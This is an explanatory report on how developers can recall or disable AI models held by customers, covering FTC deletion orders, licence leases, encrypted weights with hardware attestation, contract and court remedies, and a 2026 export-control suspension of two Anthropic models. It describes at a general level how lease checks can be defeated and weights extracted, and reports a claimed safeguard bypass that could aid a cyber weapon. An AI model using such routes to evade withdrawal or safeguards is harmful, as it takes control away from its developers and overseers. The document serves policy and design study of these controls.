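The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models because of how they obtained the training data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making a wrongdoer give up its profits. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users.

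The 2021 order against Everalbum is a useful example of how to describe derived models. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and developed face recognition technology. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from biometric data, such as face images, that the company had collected from users. Everalbum had 90 days to delete them and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The words "in whole or in part" avoid any argument about how much of the data survives in a later model. They also seem to cover merged models as well as fine-tuned ones.

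A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order over its Kurbo app, which had collected health information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The company also paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the Justice Department.

These orders show that an authority can require a company to delete a derived model as well as the data behind it. But they bind only the company, its staff and people who knowingly act with it. The Everalbum order does not require the company to recall copies from customers, and an independent business that had already bought the software would probably fall outside it. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, reported in 2022 that it had sent the sworn statements on time and that none of the technology it was selling had been trained on the app's data.

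In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Lee (2025) distinguishes deletion orders based on tainted data from those based on a model's harmful use. Tainted-data orders mainly punish and deter the company that broke the law. An order based on harm would work like a product recall, with the company telling everyone who had obtained the model to delete it. Lee found no case in which an authority had successfully ordered deletion for harm alone. If a developer trained its model lawfully and later found it dangerous, harm would be the only ground for ordering deletion.

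*Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) argues that deleting a model would probably be disproportionate in several important kinds of case, including the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI. The same objection would apply to deleting a fine-tuned model that no longer had the original's fault.

Pressure can sometimes lead a company to delete models even when no order requires it. The dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, and Clarifai trained face recognition models on them. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 without a fine and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports, and it confirmed to a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models.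 Of these cases, this is the closest to recalling a derived model from another company, and it came 12 years after OkCupid shared the photos.

The FTC has become less keen on deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that, on the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador called such remedies "the more extreme measures" but said they remained available. The FTC has also cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, after deciding that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). That order restricted a service and did not require Rytr to delete a model. If the FTC cancelled a deletion order, the company might already have deleted the model and be unable to restore it.

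## Technical means of disabling a copy on a customer's hardware

Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon's copy of Claude because the copy needed nothing from Anthropic after delivery. Before handing over the weights, a developer that wants to be able to stop a copy has to make it depend on something the developer can withhold, either a permission to run or the key that decrypts the weights. Otherwise, the developer can only ask the customer to delete the files and provide evidence of the deletion.

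### Licence leases checked online

Before a licence lease expires, the program that runs the model contacts a licence server, which checks the customer's licence and sends back a new expiry date. To withdraw the model, the developer sets the server to reject renewals. The program keeps working until its current lease runs out, then stops answering requests.

Ordinary business software has long used leased licences. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, issues them for its software from a server that it hosts online. NVIDIA's *License Server Overview* lists AI Enterprise, its software for running AI in businesses, among the products. These leases control NVIDIA's software rather than AI models, but a model developer could copy the design.

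Some software vendors let customers choose how long a licence lease lasts. According to the IT blogger terenceluk (2021), a customer's administrator can set an NVIDIA lease to any length from 10 minutes to seven days. Customers of GE's industrial software can choose from 7 to 54 days, with 21 as the default, according to GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period*. This does little harm when the purpose of a lease is to share a pool of licences among many machines, but a developer that relies on leases to withdraw a model needs to fix the length itself.

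The main weakness is that the check runs on the customer's computer, where a skilled administrator can remove it from the program or turn back the clock. NVIDIA refuses a licence when the clocks on the two machines differ by more than 10 minutes, but a mishandled daylight-saving change can also cause an honest customer to lose its licence. The weights also stay readable on the disk after the lease expires, so the customer can load them into another program.

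A simple lease therefore won't stop a customer who is determined to keep the model, but it is still useful with a cooperative customer because it also stops forgotten copies. If the insurer's contractor had kept the licence check in its version for motor claims, that version would have stopped too, even though the developer didn't know it existed.

### Offline leases

An air-gapped machine cannot contact the developer's server, so someone has to carry in a renewal file with a new expiry date. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and the program checks the signature with the matching public key. The customer can read the date but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

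NVIDIA offers a licence file for a single machine and a licence server that runs on the customer's premises. Administrators load the server by hand with files from NVIDIA, and it then issues ordinary leases to machines on the local network. The files for recent versions of the server last three years. If a model developer used three-year files and its customers had installed them at evenly spread times, a refusal to renew would take 18 months on average to stop a copy. Monthly files would cut the average to about 15 days, but someone would have to take a file through the site's security checks 12 times a year.

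Researchers working on export controls have proposed building offline licences into AI chips. In some designs, the chip would count the calculations it performs and stop or slow down when it had used up its allowance, unless the owner installed a new signed licence. Because the limit is on calculations rather than time, a customer couldn't extend the licence by turning back the clock. But the licence covers everything that runs on the chip, so refusing to renew it would stop the customer's other models too. To withdraw only one model, a developer would need a licence tied to that model.

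### The length of a lease

Suppose a lease lasts L days, the program renews it only when it runs out, and renewal times are evenly spread. When the developer starts refusing renewals, a copy has between zero and L days left, so it stops after L/2 days on average and L days at worst.

A copy stops if its licence isn't renewed, whether the licence server refuses the renewal or fails. If each copy must renew every L days and the server is down for one day, about one copy in L stops. Those copies are out of service for half a day on average.

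| Lease | Average time to stop after refusal | Longest time | Copies that stop during a one-day server failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | All |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | About 14% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | About 3% |

Renewing a lease early protects customers better from server failures but makes withdrawal slower. If the program renews a seven-day lease every day, it always has at least six days left, so a shorter server failure won't stop it. But a refusal to renew then takes 6.5 days on average to stop a copy, instead of 3.5 when the program renews only at expiry. In general, if the program renews an L-day lease every r days, a copy can always survive a server failure of up to L − r days, and a refusal takes L − r/2 days on average to stop it.

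For connected copies, the developer can largely avoid this trade-off by adding a signed stop order. The program checks for an order every few minutes and stops as soon as it receives one. If the server fails to answer, the program keeps running until its lease runs out. With a 30-day lease renewed daily, the copy could keep running through a 29-day server failure, and the developer could still stop it within minutes. A customer could block the order by disconnecting the machine, but the copy would then stop within 30 days.

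The developer cannot send a stop command to an air-gapped copy, so the length of the lease determines how quickly it can withdraw the copy. Such customers can still guard against equipment failure, as NVIDIA lets them link up to nine local licence servers so that another takes over if the main one fails.

### Encrypted weights and protected hardware

The developer can deliver the weights encrypted to prevent a customer from removing the licence check and running the weights in another program. Encrypting the disk isn't enough. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that running a model requires direct access to the values of its weights. The program therefore has to decrypt them first, and on an ordinary computer an administrator could then copy them from memory.

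Confidential computing uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protection holds even if someone has compromised the operating system. Some recent NVIDIA chips extend it to the GPU, the processor that does most of a model's calculations. Before the environment receives the decryption key, it has to provide attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of what the environment is running.

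NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the exchange in detail. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, signs the program that will run them and writes a policy with the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The customer's operator and the supplier of the security software register digital fingerprints of the approved software and hardware settings.
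3. The customer's computer starts the program inside a protected virtual machine and records fingerprints of the software it loads.
4. The protected machine requests the key from a key server.
5. A verifier working with the key server supplies a random number that is valid for one exchange.
6. The protected machine returns signed evidence about its processor, GPU and software. The evidence includes the random number, so nobody can reuse a recording of an earlier reply.
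7. The verifier compares the evidence with the registered fingerprints and the policy. It rejects out-of-date evidence, unexpected firmware and disabled security features.
8. If everything matches, the key server sends the key to the protected machine over a secure channel. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The developer withdraws the model by disabling its decryption key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* prescribes tests in which decryption then fails at startup and the service does not run. But a running copy already has its key and might continue until someone restarts it.

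The developer can close this gap by putting the key on a lease as well. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating each release of the key as a "renewable lease", which lapses if a later check shows that the machine no longer matches its approved setup. The Weight Custody Manifest, a draft open standard from the security company OPAQUE, similarly requires the running program to renew its authorisation on schedule. If the program misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

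It also matters who controls the key server. In NVIDIA's design for virtual machines, the developer loads the keys and the policy into a server on the customer's premises. If the customer disconnected it from outside networks, the server could keep releasing keys under the old policy, so the policy needs an expiry date.

### Products, speed and security

Several companies already sell or use this technology for models on customers' premises. The security company Fortanix quotes an engineer at the voice-model company ElevenLabs as saying that the technology lets government, healthcare and finance organisations run ElevenLabs' models on their own servers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as users. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar system for releasing keys.

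Vendors mostly present the technology as protection against theft, but a developer can also use it to withdraw a model. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* includes "emergency disablement", which stops the release of keys even to approved copies. It requires a record of who disabled the keys, why, what this affected and how to approve recovery.

OPAQUE's standard is less mature. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on a real NVIDIA H100 GPU and on protected AMD and Intel servers (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). But the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and the public tests skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. A developer would have to test the system on the machines its customer plans to use.

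Confidential computing slows a model only slightly if engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same computer with the protection on and off. Well-configured models lost about 1–3% of their speed, while standard software lost 30–40%. The calculations took no longer, and the delay came mainly from encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

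In one test, a program sent the GPU about 181 separate instructions for each step of generating text, and the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the researchers bundled the instructions together, the slowdown fell to 4%. With the protection, training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, which matters to customers that fine-tune models inside the protected environment. The researchers, Asad and Grunseid, work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They did not measure how long startup and attestation take.

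Independent results are similar. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured losses of 4–8% on the older H100, and smaller losses with larger workloads. Earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that swapping one model for another took longer in protected mode, so a customer moving to a fallback model should allow extra time.

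Security is the bigger uncertainty. Researchers have broken protected hardware before, including through physical attacks, and a customer with a delivered copy keeps the machine in its own building. Pogorelec notes that no one can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. Anyone who extracts the decrypted weights once can run them elsewhere, and no lease will stop that copy. Protected hardware should stop careless staff and most thieves, but a developer shouldn't count on it against a government with a well-equipped laboratory.

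### Proof of deletion

If the customer agrees to delete the model, the developer will want evidence of the deletion, usually a signed statement from a responsible manager, like Clarifai's certificate to the FTC. Such a statement is only as reliable as the customer's records, and an honest manager may not know about a backup.

Hardware evidence can help. For example, a protected program could report that it has wiped its key. But Imran Siddique of OPAQUE warns in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that a change of status in the software does not prove that the key has gone from memory. Evidence from one machine also cannot show that no other machine has a copy.

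If the customer has only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, its backups are useless without the key. The developer can leave the encrypted files where they are, but has to find and destroy every copy of the key, which should exist in only a few places. Engineers call this cryptographic erasure.

The key server's log records which machines received the key. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, each entry includes the virtual machine's identity, the software version and the time. A developer that receives these logs has much of the inventory of copies it needs for a recall. It should arrange in advance to receive them, because a customer in a dispute may not want to send them.

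These methods work only if the decrypted weights never leave the protected environment. Siddique points out that an approved program that can export the weights can still do so after passing attestation. The developer therefore has to review the program before approving it. Fine-tuned versions need the same encryption as the original, or the customer could keep running them after the developer disabled the original's key.

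### Attackers, hospitals and armies

Any system that lets a developer stop its customers' copies could let an attacker do the same. Someone who stole the developer's signing key could send a stop order to every customer at once. If leases are short, an attacker could also stop the copies without the key by taking the licence server offline for a day or two. Longer leases and backup servers protect against such an outage but not against a stolen key.

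The developer can guard against a stolen key by requiring two parties to sign each stop order. OPAQUE's standard already requires two signatures, from the developer and from a custodian, on the policy for releasing keys. Under a similar rule for stop orders, neither a thief with one key nor a rogue employee could shut down a hospital's model alone. A customer acting as the second signer could block the recall of its own copy by refusing to sign, so the role could instead go to an independent company with staff on call at night.

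Even a legitimate shutdown can be dangerous. Microsoft lists hospitals, factories and vehicles among the places where customers run models on their own equipment, and says that high-consequence actions need safeguards such as independent approval or fail-safe behaviour. If a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters, doctors can write them for a week instead, but if the model monitors patients' readings for signs of sepsis, patients could die after a sudden shutdown unless the nurses know about it and have another way to check.

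A staged shutdown gives the customer time to adjust. The program might first stop accepting new users, then finish current tasks, and then hand over to a fallback before it shuts down. The developer and the customer can agree on the stages in advance, with shorter stages for more serious faults. The customer should rehearse the shutdown, because an untested fallback may fail when it is needed.

A local override could also let the customer keep the model running for a limited time, provided the customer reports using it. The "break-glass" emergency procedure in NVIDIA's design only lets the operator restart or replace the protected machine. It doesn't provide the key, so it cannot reverse a refusal. An override would need something like a sealed emergency lease, which the hospital could open once for three more days of use. Opening it would create a signed record for the developer.

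Whether an override is safe depends on the fault. If the developer finds that the sepsis model can also help someone make a nerve agent, three more days of use in a hospital with trustworthy staff would add little risk, unless someone was trying to steal the weights. But if the model has started to miss sepsis, the hospital should stop relying on it immediately. The developer could state in each stop order whether the override is available.

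After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, some military buyers may reject any remote control by the developer. They may accept an offline lease more easily, because its expiry date is known in advance and the developer cannot end it early during a mission. A commander can renew it before a mission. The developer could still use the next renewal as leverage, and a faulty model would keep running until the lease expired.

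A government could instead insist on countersigning every stop order. The developer could not then disable the model against the government's wishes, but once both agreed it was faulty, they could stop every connected copy within minutes.

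## Enforcing withdrawal against a customer who refuses

If a customer responds to a stop notice by saying it will keep the model, the developer can press its demand, disable the copy, ask a court for an order or sue for money. No reported court decision appears to involve a customer that kept an AI model after its developer had declared it unsafe, so lawyers have to reason from disputes over ordinary software, most of which began with an unpaid bill.

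The times below are rough estimates for the United States.

| Step | What the developer has to show | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and demand | A clause that ends the customer's right to use the model | Days to weeks |
| Remote disabling | A clause that permits it, and usually a warning | Minutes, once any notice period is over |
| Injunction | Probable success at trial, and harm that money cannot repair | Days for a temporary order, weeks or months for a longer one |
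| Damages | A breach and a financial loss | Often more than a year |

### Notice and demand

A demand letter costs little, and the later steps usually depend on it. It should name the exact version, the clause that ends the licence, what the customer must do and the deadline. A customer that keeps using the model after a valid notice is knowingly breaking the contract and is more exposed to legal claims from others. If the insurer with the tampered claims model ignores a warning and the model then approves a run of false claims, the insurer's managers will struggle to convince shareholders that the losses were unforeseeable.

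The letter can backfire if the developer has no right to make the demand. The drug company with 16 months left on its licence could claim that the developer is refusing to honour the contract, then stop paying and sue. A developer without that right is safer sending a warning and a request. Any frank description of the fault also helps a customer claim that it bought a defective product, so the developer's lawyers may want a vague letter, but that is less likely to persuade the customer.

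### Switching off the customer's copy

In 1990 Logisticon, a small Silicon Valley company, was building warehouse software for the cosmetics maker Revlon and had a telephone link to Revlon's computers for development and testing. Revlon was unhappy with the first phase, withheld part of the payment and cancelled the rest of the contract. Logisticon then dialled in and disabled the software. *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (Gitter, 1993) reports that this stopped work for three days, disrupted Revlon's two main distribution centres and delayed $20 million of deliveries. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* puts the disputed bill at $180,000 and reports that Revlon had no warning.

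In its lawsuit, Revlon accused Logisticon of "extortionate acts", while Logisticon called the shutdown a "repossession" (The Seattle Times, *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone*, 1990). Logisticon restored the software on 19 October. The companies settled on undisclosed terms, so no court decided which description was right.

A court did rule on a similar shutdown the following year. Automatic Data Processing (ADP) had licensed software to Jack Farrell Implement, a farm equipment dealer, under a contract that let ADP cancel the licence if the dealer defaulted. Farrell fell behind on its payments. On 30 June 1987 ADP warned that it would end the service on 8 July, which it did by switching the software off. Farrell paid, and ADP promptly switched the software back on.

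Farrell later accused ADP of extortion, trespass and unlawful access to its computers. In *American Computer v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected all these claims. It held that ADP had "a legal right to deactivate" the software under the contract. Farrell had agreed to let ADP into its system, so it could not later call the access unauthorised.

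Both vendors used a connection that the customer had given them. ADP also had a cancellation clause and had given eight days' notice, and its customer admitted knowing what would happen if it didn't pay. Gitter cites two cases that went against vendors without such advantages. In 1988 a federal court in Oklahoma issued an injunction against a vendor that had hidden a disabling device in its software, and in 1991 a Missouri court awarded punitive damages against a programmer who used a software lock to enforce a contract. English law can be just as strict. Pinsent Masons' *Rubicon Computer Systems Limited v United Paints Limited* describes an appeal in which the court treated a supplier's time lock as a breach that ended the whole contract, hardware as well as software.

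ADP's victory is of limited use to a developer with a safety problem, because Farrell had stopped paying. The drug company has paid on time, so disabling its model without a clause to support it would look more like the Revlon shutdown, even with a better motive. The developer might also break the federal computer crime law, which covers people who exceed their access. Gitter points out that a customer that gives access for development and testing can argue that it never agreed to a repossession. A customer that gives access for installing updates could likewise argue that it never agreed to a stop order.

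### UCITA's change of mind

The commissioners who draft model laws for the American states tried to settle the question in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), but only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia passed laws to keep it from applying to their residents, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Amendments to the Uniform Computer Information Transaction Act* (2003).

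Virginia still has the original section 816 on "electronic self-help", the Act's term for enforcing a cancelled licence by electronic means. Under the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, a customer must agree to the practice separately from accepting the licence as a whole. Before using it, the vendor must give a named person at the customer 45 days' notice and describe the breach. A vendor that skips the notice can be liable for the customer's lost business even if the licence excludes such losses. Either side can ask for a prompt court hearing.

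In 2002 the commissioners abandoned this compromise and banned the practice, directing vendors to a faster court remedy instead, according to their announcement, *Amendments to UCITA approved*. The ban didn't change the laws already in force in Virginia and Maryland. Miriam Nisbet, an opponent quoted in the Associated Press' *Group OKs Changes for Internet Commerce*, thought the amendment too narrow because vendors could still disable software for other reasons after "reasonable notice". LawJournalNewsletters' *Developments of Note* (2003) reported that the commissioners stopped supporting the whole Act on 31 July 2003, citing a lack of acceptance and political opposition.

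Even the permissive original would work poorly for a safety withdrawal. Forty-five days is too long to wait if a model is approving fraudulent claims. The original also forbids a shutdown that the vendor has reason to know will seriously harm public health or safety. That would sensibly protect patients whose nurses rely on a sepsis monitor, but it doesn't account for the harm from leaving a dangerous model running.

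Virginia law is more lenient towards limits built into the software from the start. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic regulation of performance* lets a vendor include an automatic restraint if the contract authorises it. The vendor may not use this section to punish a breach, but refusing to stop an authorised restraint from taking effect does not count as self-help. A developer that lets a licence lease lapse therefore seems to be in a stronger position than one that sends a stop order halfway through the lease, provided the contract describes the lease. The restraint also must not lock customers out of their own information, so the insurer would still need access to its old claims after the model stopped.

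Few customers' contracts fall under this law, and American law more widely is unsettled. Lenders now face the same question of whether they may remotely disable cars and other connected goods bought on credit. According to the ALI Adviser, that question has "no clear answer in commercial law".

### Asking a court for an injunction

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. To get one before trial in a US federal court, the developer has to show that it will probably win the case, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that the order serves the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two, sometimes without hearing from the customer, in which case the order normally lasts up to 14 days. The developer may have to put up money to cover the customer's losses if the order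 turns out to be wrong.

A developer with no contractual right to stop the customer will usually fail the first requirement, however dangerous the model is. The second is difficult even with a good contract, because the developer must show harm to itself, such as losing control of secret weights or having its name attached to an attack, and most of the danger falls on other people. Harm to them counts towards the public interest.

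Judges are sceptical of predictions without evidence. Internet Cases' *Software reseller not entitled to preliminary injunction to protect customer relationships* describes a 2024 Pennsylvania case in which a company feared that its software supplier would not restore its access even after payment. The court called this speculative because the supplier had made concrete offers. A developer has strong evidence if it can show the court its tampered model approving a false claim. If it believes instead that the model might help somebody make a weapon, it needs expert evidence and will want the judge to keep the prompts out of the public record. Delay also weakens the case, because a developer that has known of the danger for three months will struggle to explain why its request is now urgent.

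The order can bind the customer's staff, as well as contractors who know about it and are helping the customer. Anyone who disobeys risks fines or jail for contempt of court. A judge will probably be more willing to order the customer to stop using the weights than to delete them, since deletion would leave nothing to give back if the customer won at trial. The developer could propose that the customer keep an encrypted copy while a neutral third party holds the key.

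### Suing for damages

Contract damages compensate the developer for its own loss. If a customer runs a model for six months after its licence ends, that loss may be little more than six months' fees. People harmed by the model's mistakes would have to bring their own claims. The customer could also counterclaim over the faulty model for more than it owes.

A damages claim is a poor way to stop a customer from using a dangerous model, although the threat of one may persuade a customer to comply if it is only trying to avoid the cost of switching. In some cases copyright law allows larger awards, which can include the infringer's profits, but only if copyright protects the weights.

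### Does copyright protect weights?

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If the insurer's contractor sells a copy of the claims model to a start-up, the developer can sue the insurer, and perhaps the contractor, but it has no agreement with the start-up. Copyright would solve this because it applies to anyone who copies a protected work, and American courts have held that loading software into a computer's memory makes a copy. The start-up would infringe the copyright every time it loaded the model into memory.

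Weights may not qualify for copyright, which protects human expression, because a training program sets the numbers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) compares weights with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Both are unreadable to most people, but only object code is translated from something a programmer wrote. Weights are also functional, and copyright excludes systems and processes. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, relies on this exclusion and regards it as a deliberate limit in the law, but one that has not stopped companies from gaining exclusive control by other means.

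The arguments for copyright in the weights are weaker but not hopeless. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* notes that the law already protects compiled code, which also consists of numbers. A developer might also argue that its engineers made creative choices about the training data, although those choices are only distantly related to the final numbers. Copyright more clearly protects the program that runs the weights, but the start-up can load the weights into a different program.

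A developer might also rely on a separate right that European law gives companies that invest in making a database. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover weights, including those of a fine-tuned model. That argument is harder to make because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the investment must go into collecting existing material rather than creating new data, and training arguably creates the weights. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, so an American developer might not have it.

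### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is the more promising route for weights the developer has never published. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) advises companies to use copyright for their code and trade secrets for their weights. In the United States, a trade secret must have economic value because others do not know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encrypted delivery and access logs help prove those steps. Courts are still working out how the rules apply, and *Protecting AI As a Trade Secret Can Create a ‘Goldilocks’ Problem* (Baake, 2026) reports that they face the question increasingly often.

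The developer can bring a trade secret claim against the start-up if the start-up knew, or had reason to know, that the contractor had no right to sell the weights. If the start-up bought them in good faith, it would have that knowledge once the developer informed it by letter. In extraordinary circumstances, a federal judge can also order officers to seize a trade secret without warning the person who holds it, but must then hold a hearing within seven days.

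Trade secret protection ends once the secret is public, so it cannot help with openly downloadable weights such as WizardLM-2. It can also conflict with copyright. American developers have to register a work before suing for infringement, and Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* warns that at least part of the copy they deposit becomes public.

Contracts can sidestep these doubts between the parties. A template for corporate buyers in *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues) defines "Model Intellectual Property" to include all rights in the weights, without settling which rights exist. The start-up signed no contract, so it could still dispute all of those rights.

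### UsedSoft and perpetual licences

Oracle let customers download its software under licences that had no end date but barred them from transferring it. A German company, UsedSoft, resold licences that customers no longer needed. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Oracle had in effect sold each copy, since the customer had paid a fee for the right to use it indefinitely. Oracle therefore could not use copyright to block a resale, provided the first customer made its own copy unusable.

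If the same rule applied to weights, an insurer with a perpetual licence could sell its copy to another company. The developer would have no contract with the buyer and no copyright claim to stop the sale, and its record of who holds copies would be wrong. UsedSoft concerned resale, so it did not decide whether a seller can recall a dangerous copy. But a customer could use its reasoning to argue that a developer can't take back a copy it has sold.

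The rule probably does not extend to weights. The Court based it on a directive about computer programs, and in 2019 it declined to apply it to e-books. Weights are data that a program reads, which makes them more like e-books, although a customer would reply that they perform most of the functions that a program used to perform. If weights have no copyright protection at all, a sale has nothing to exhaust, and the developer has to control resale through its contract and trade secrets.

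A developer can largely avoid the problem by licensing the weights for a fixed term. American law gives the developer more freedom, since a federal appeals court held in 2010 that a customer of the software company Autodesk was only a licensee because the company had kept title and restricted use and transfer.

### If either side goes bankrupt

When a customer files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay stops creditors from seizing its property on their own. Gitter notes that the stay bars software vendors from repossessing software themselves unless the court lifts the stay. A developer that sends a stop order to a bankrupt customer may therefore break the law even if its contract allows the order. The developer should first ask the judge for permission, which could take weeks if the customer objects. The stay generally doesn't prevent a government agency from enforcing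 safety law, so an agency might be able to act sooner.

Bankruptcy also makes copies harder to trace. The staff who knew where the weights were may have left, and whoever is closing down the business may sell the servers without wiping them.

The developer can also go bankrupt. American bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company reject its ongoing contracts, and before 1988 this could leave its licensees without the technology they had licensed. Congress then added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If a bankrupt licensor rejects a licence of intellectual property, the licensee can now keep using the technology for the rest of the term, as long as it keeps paying royalties. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so secret weights should qualify even if copyright doesn't protect them.

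The customer keeps its rights as they stood before the bankruptcy, so a recall clause in the licence should survive too, though there may be nobody left to use it. The section does not require the bankrupt developer to keep supplying patches or support. It is less clear whether the developer must keep renewing a licence lease, and every leased copy will stop if nobody keeps the licence server running. The customer could argue that withholding renewals interferes with its right to use the model, while the developer's trustee could answer that running the server is a service the company no longer has to provide.

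### The customer's case

A customer that loses access to a model can sue for wrongful suspension, but it has to show that the contract did not allow the shutdown or that the developer skipped a required step such as notice. The developer will rely on the contract's limits on liability, which may not cover a deliberate shutdown. Customers can also go to court before a service ends, as some VMware users have done over support.

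A customer may find it difficult to get the model switched back on. An English software supplier, R&R, used a remote lock against a customer, Blade, in a dispute over money. Blade had its data on its own server but could not read it without R&R's software. The High Court still refused a temporary injunction, according to Pinsent Masons, because Blade had not shown that refusing the order carried a sufficiently greater risk of injustice than granting it. A customer would have a harder task after a safety withdrawal, because it would be asking a judge to restore a model that its maker calls dangerous.

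The customer's second argument is reliance. If the developer promised that a model would be available until a certain date, and the customer reasonably spent money because of that promise, an American court may enforce the promise even without a formal contract. This argument is strongest when the promise was specific. A published retirement date is poor evidence if the developer labels it tentative or includes an exception for safety. The customer may have a better argument if the developer knew about the fault and kept accepting fees for months, because that suggests the developer did not regard the fault as a reason to end the licence.

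Some customers also have legal duties to keep their services running. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms that depend on an outside technology service for a critical or important function must have a tested plan for leaving it without disrupting their business. Their contracts must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. A hosted claims model that an insurer relies on could easily fall under these rules. It is less clear that they cover weights the insurer runs itself with no continuing service from the developer.

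DORA does not give an insurer a general right to keep a dangerous model. Its duties fall on the insurer, which must negotiate the transition period with its supplier. But once the contract includes that period, a developer that cuts off the service without honouring it may be in breach, unless the contract makes an exception for safety. DORA also requires contracts to let the insurer leave a supplier that shows weaknesses in managing technology risks, so an insurer that keeps using a model after learning that it has been approving false claims may have to explain why to its regulator. An insurer that has prepared and tested its exit plan also has less reason to refuse a withdrawal, since it should already know how to process claims without the model.

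## Withdrawal on a government's order

Governments can sometimes stop the use of a model even when the licence gives the developer no right to withdraw it. But most of the orders they can issue are addressed to the developer or the seller, and these orders cut off future access much more reliably than they retrieve copies customers already hold.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's suspended models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who look for weaknesses in software to fix them.

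| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic shuts out everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

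Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although its safeguards were weaker. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for an attached list of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, writing that talks had "yielded significant progress". The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 had to wait for a better safeguard because officials could not vet the general public as they could a short list of organisations.

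That safeguard was the new classifier. Anthropic also promised the government that it would give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick's 30 June announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them.

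### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that it could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused, and he accused it of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

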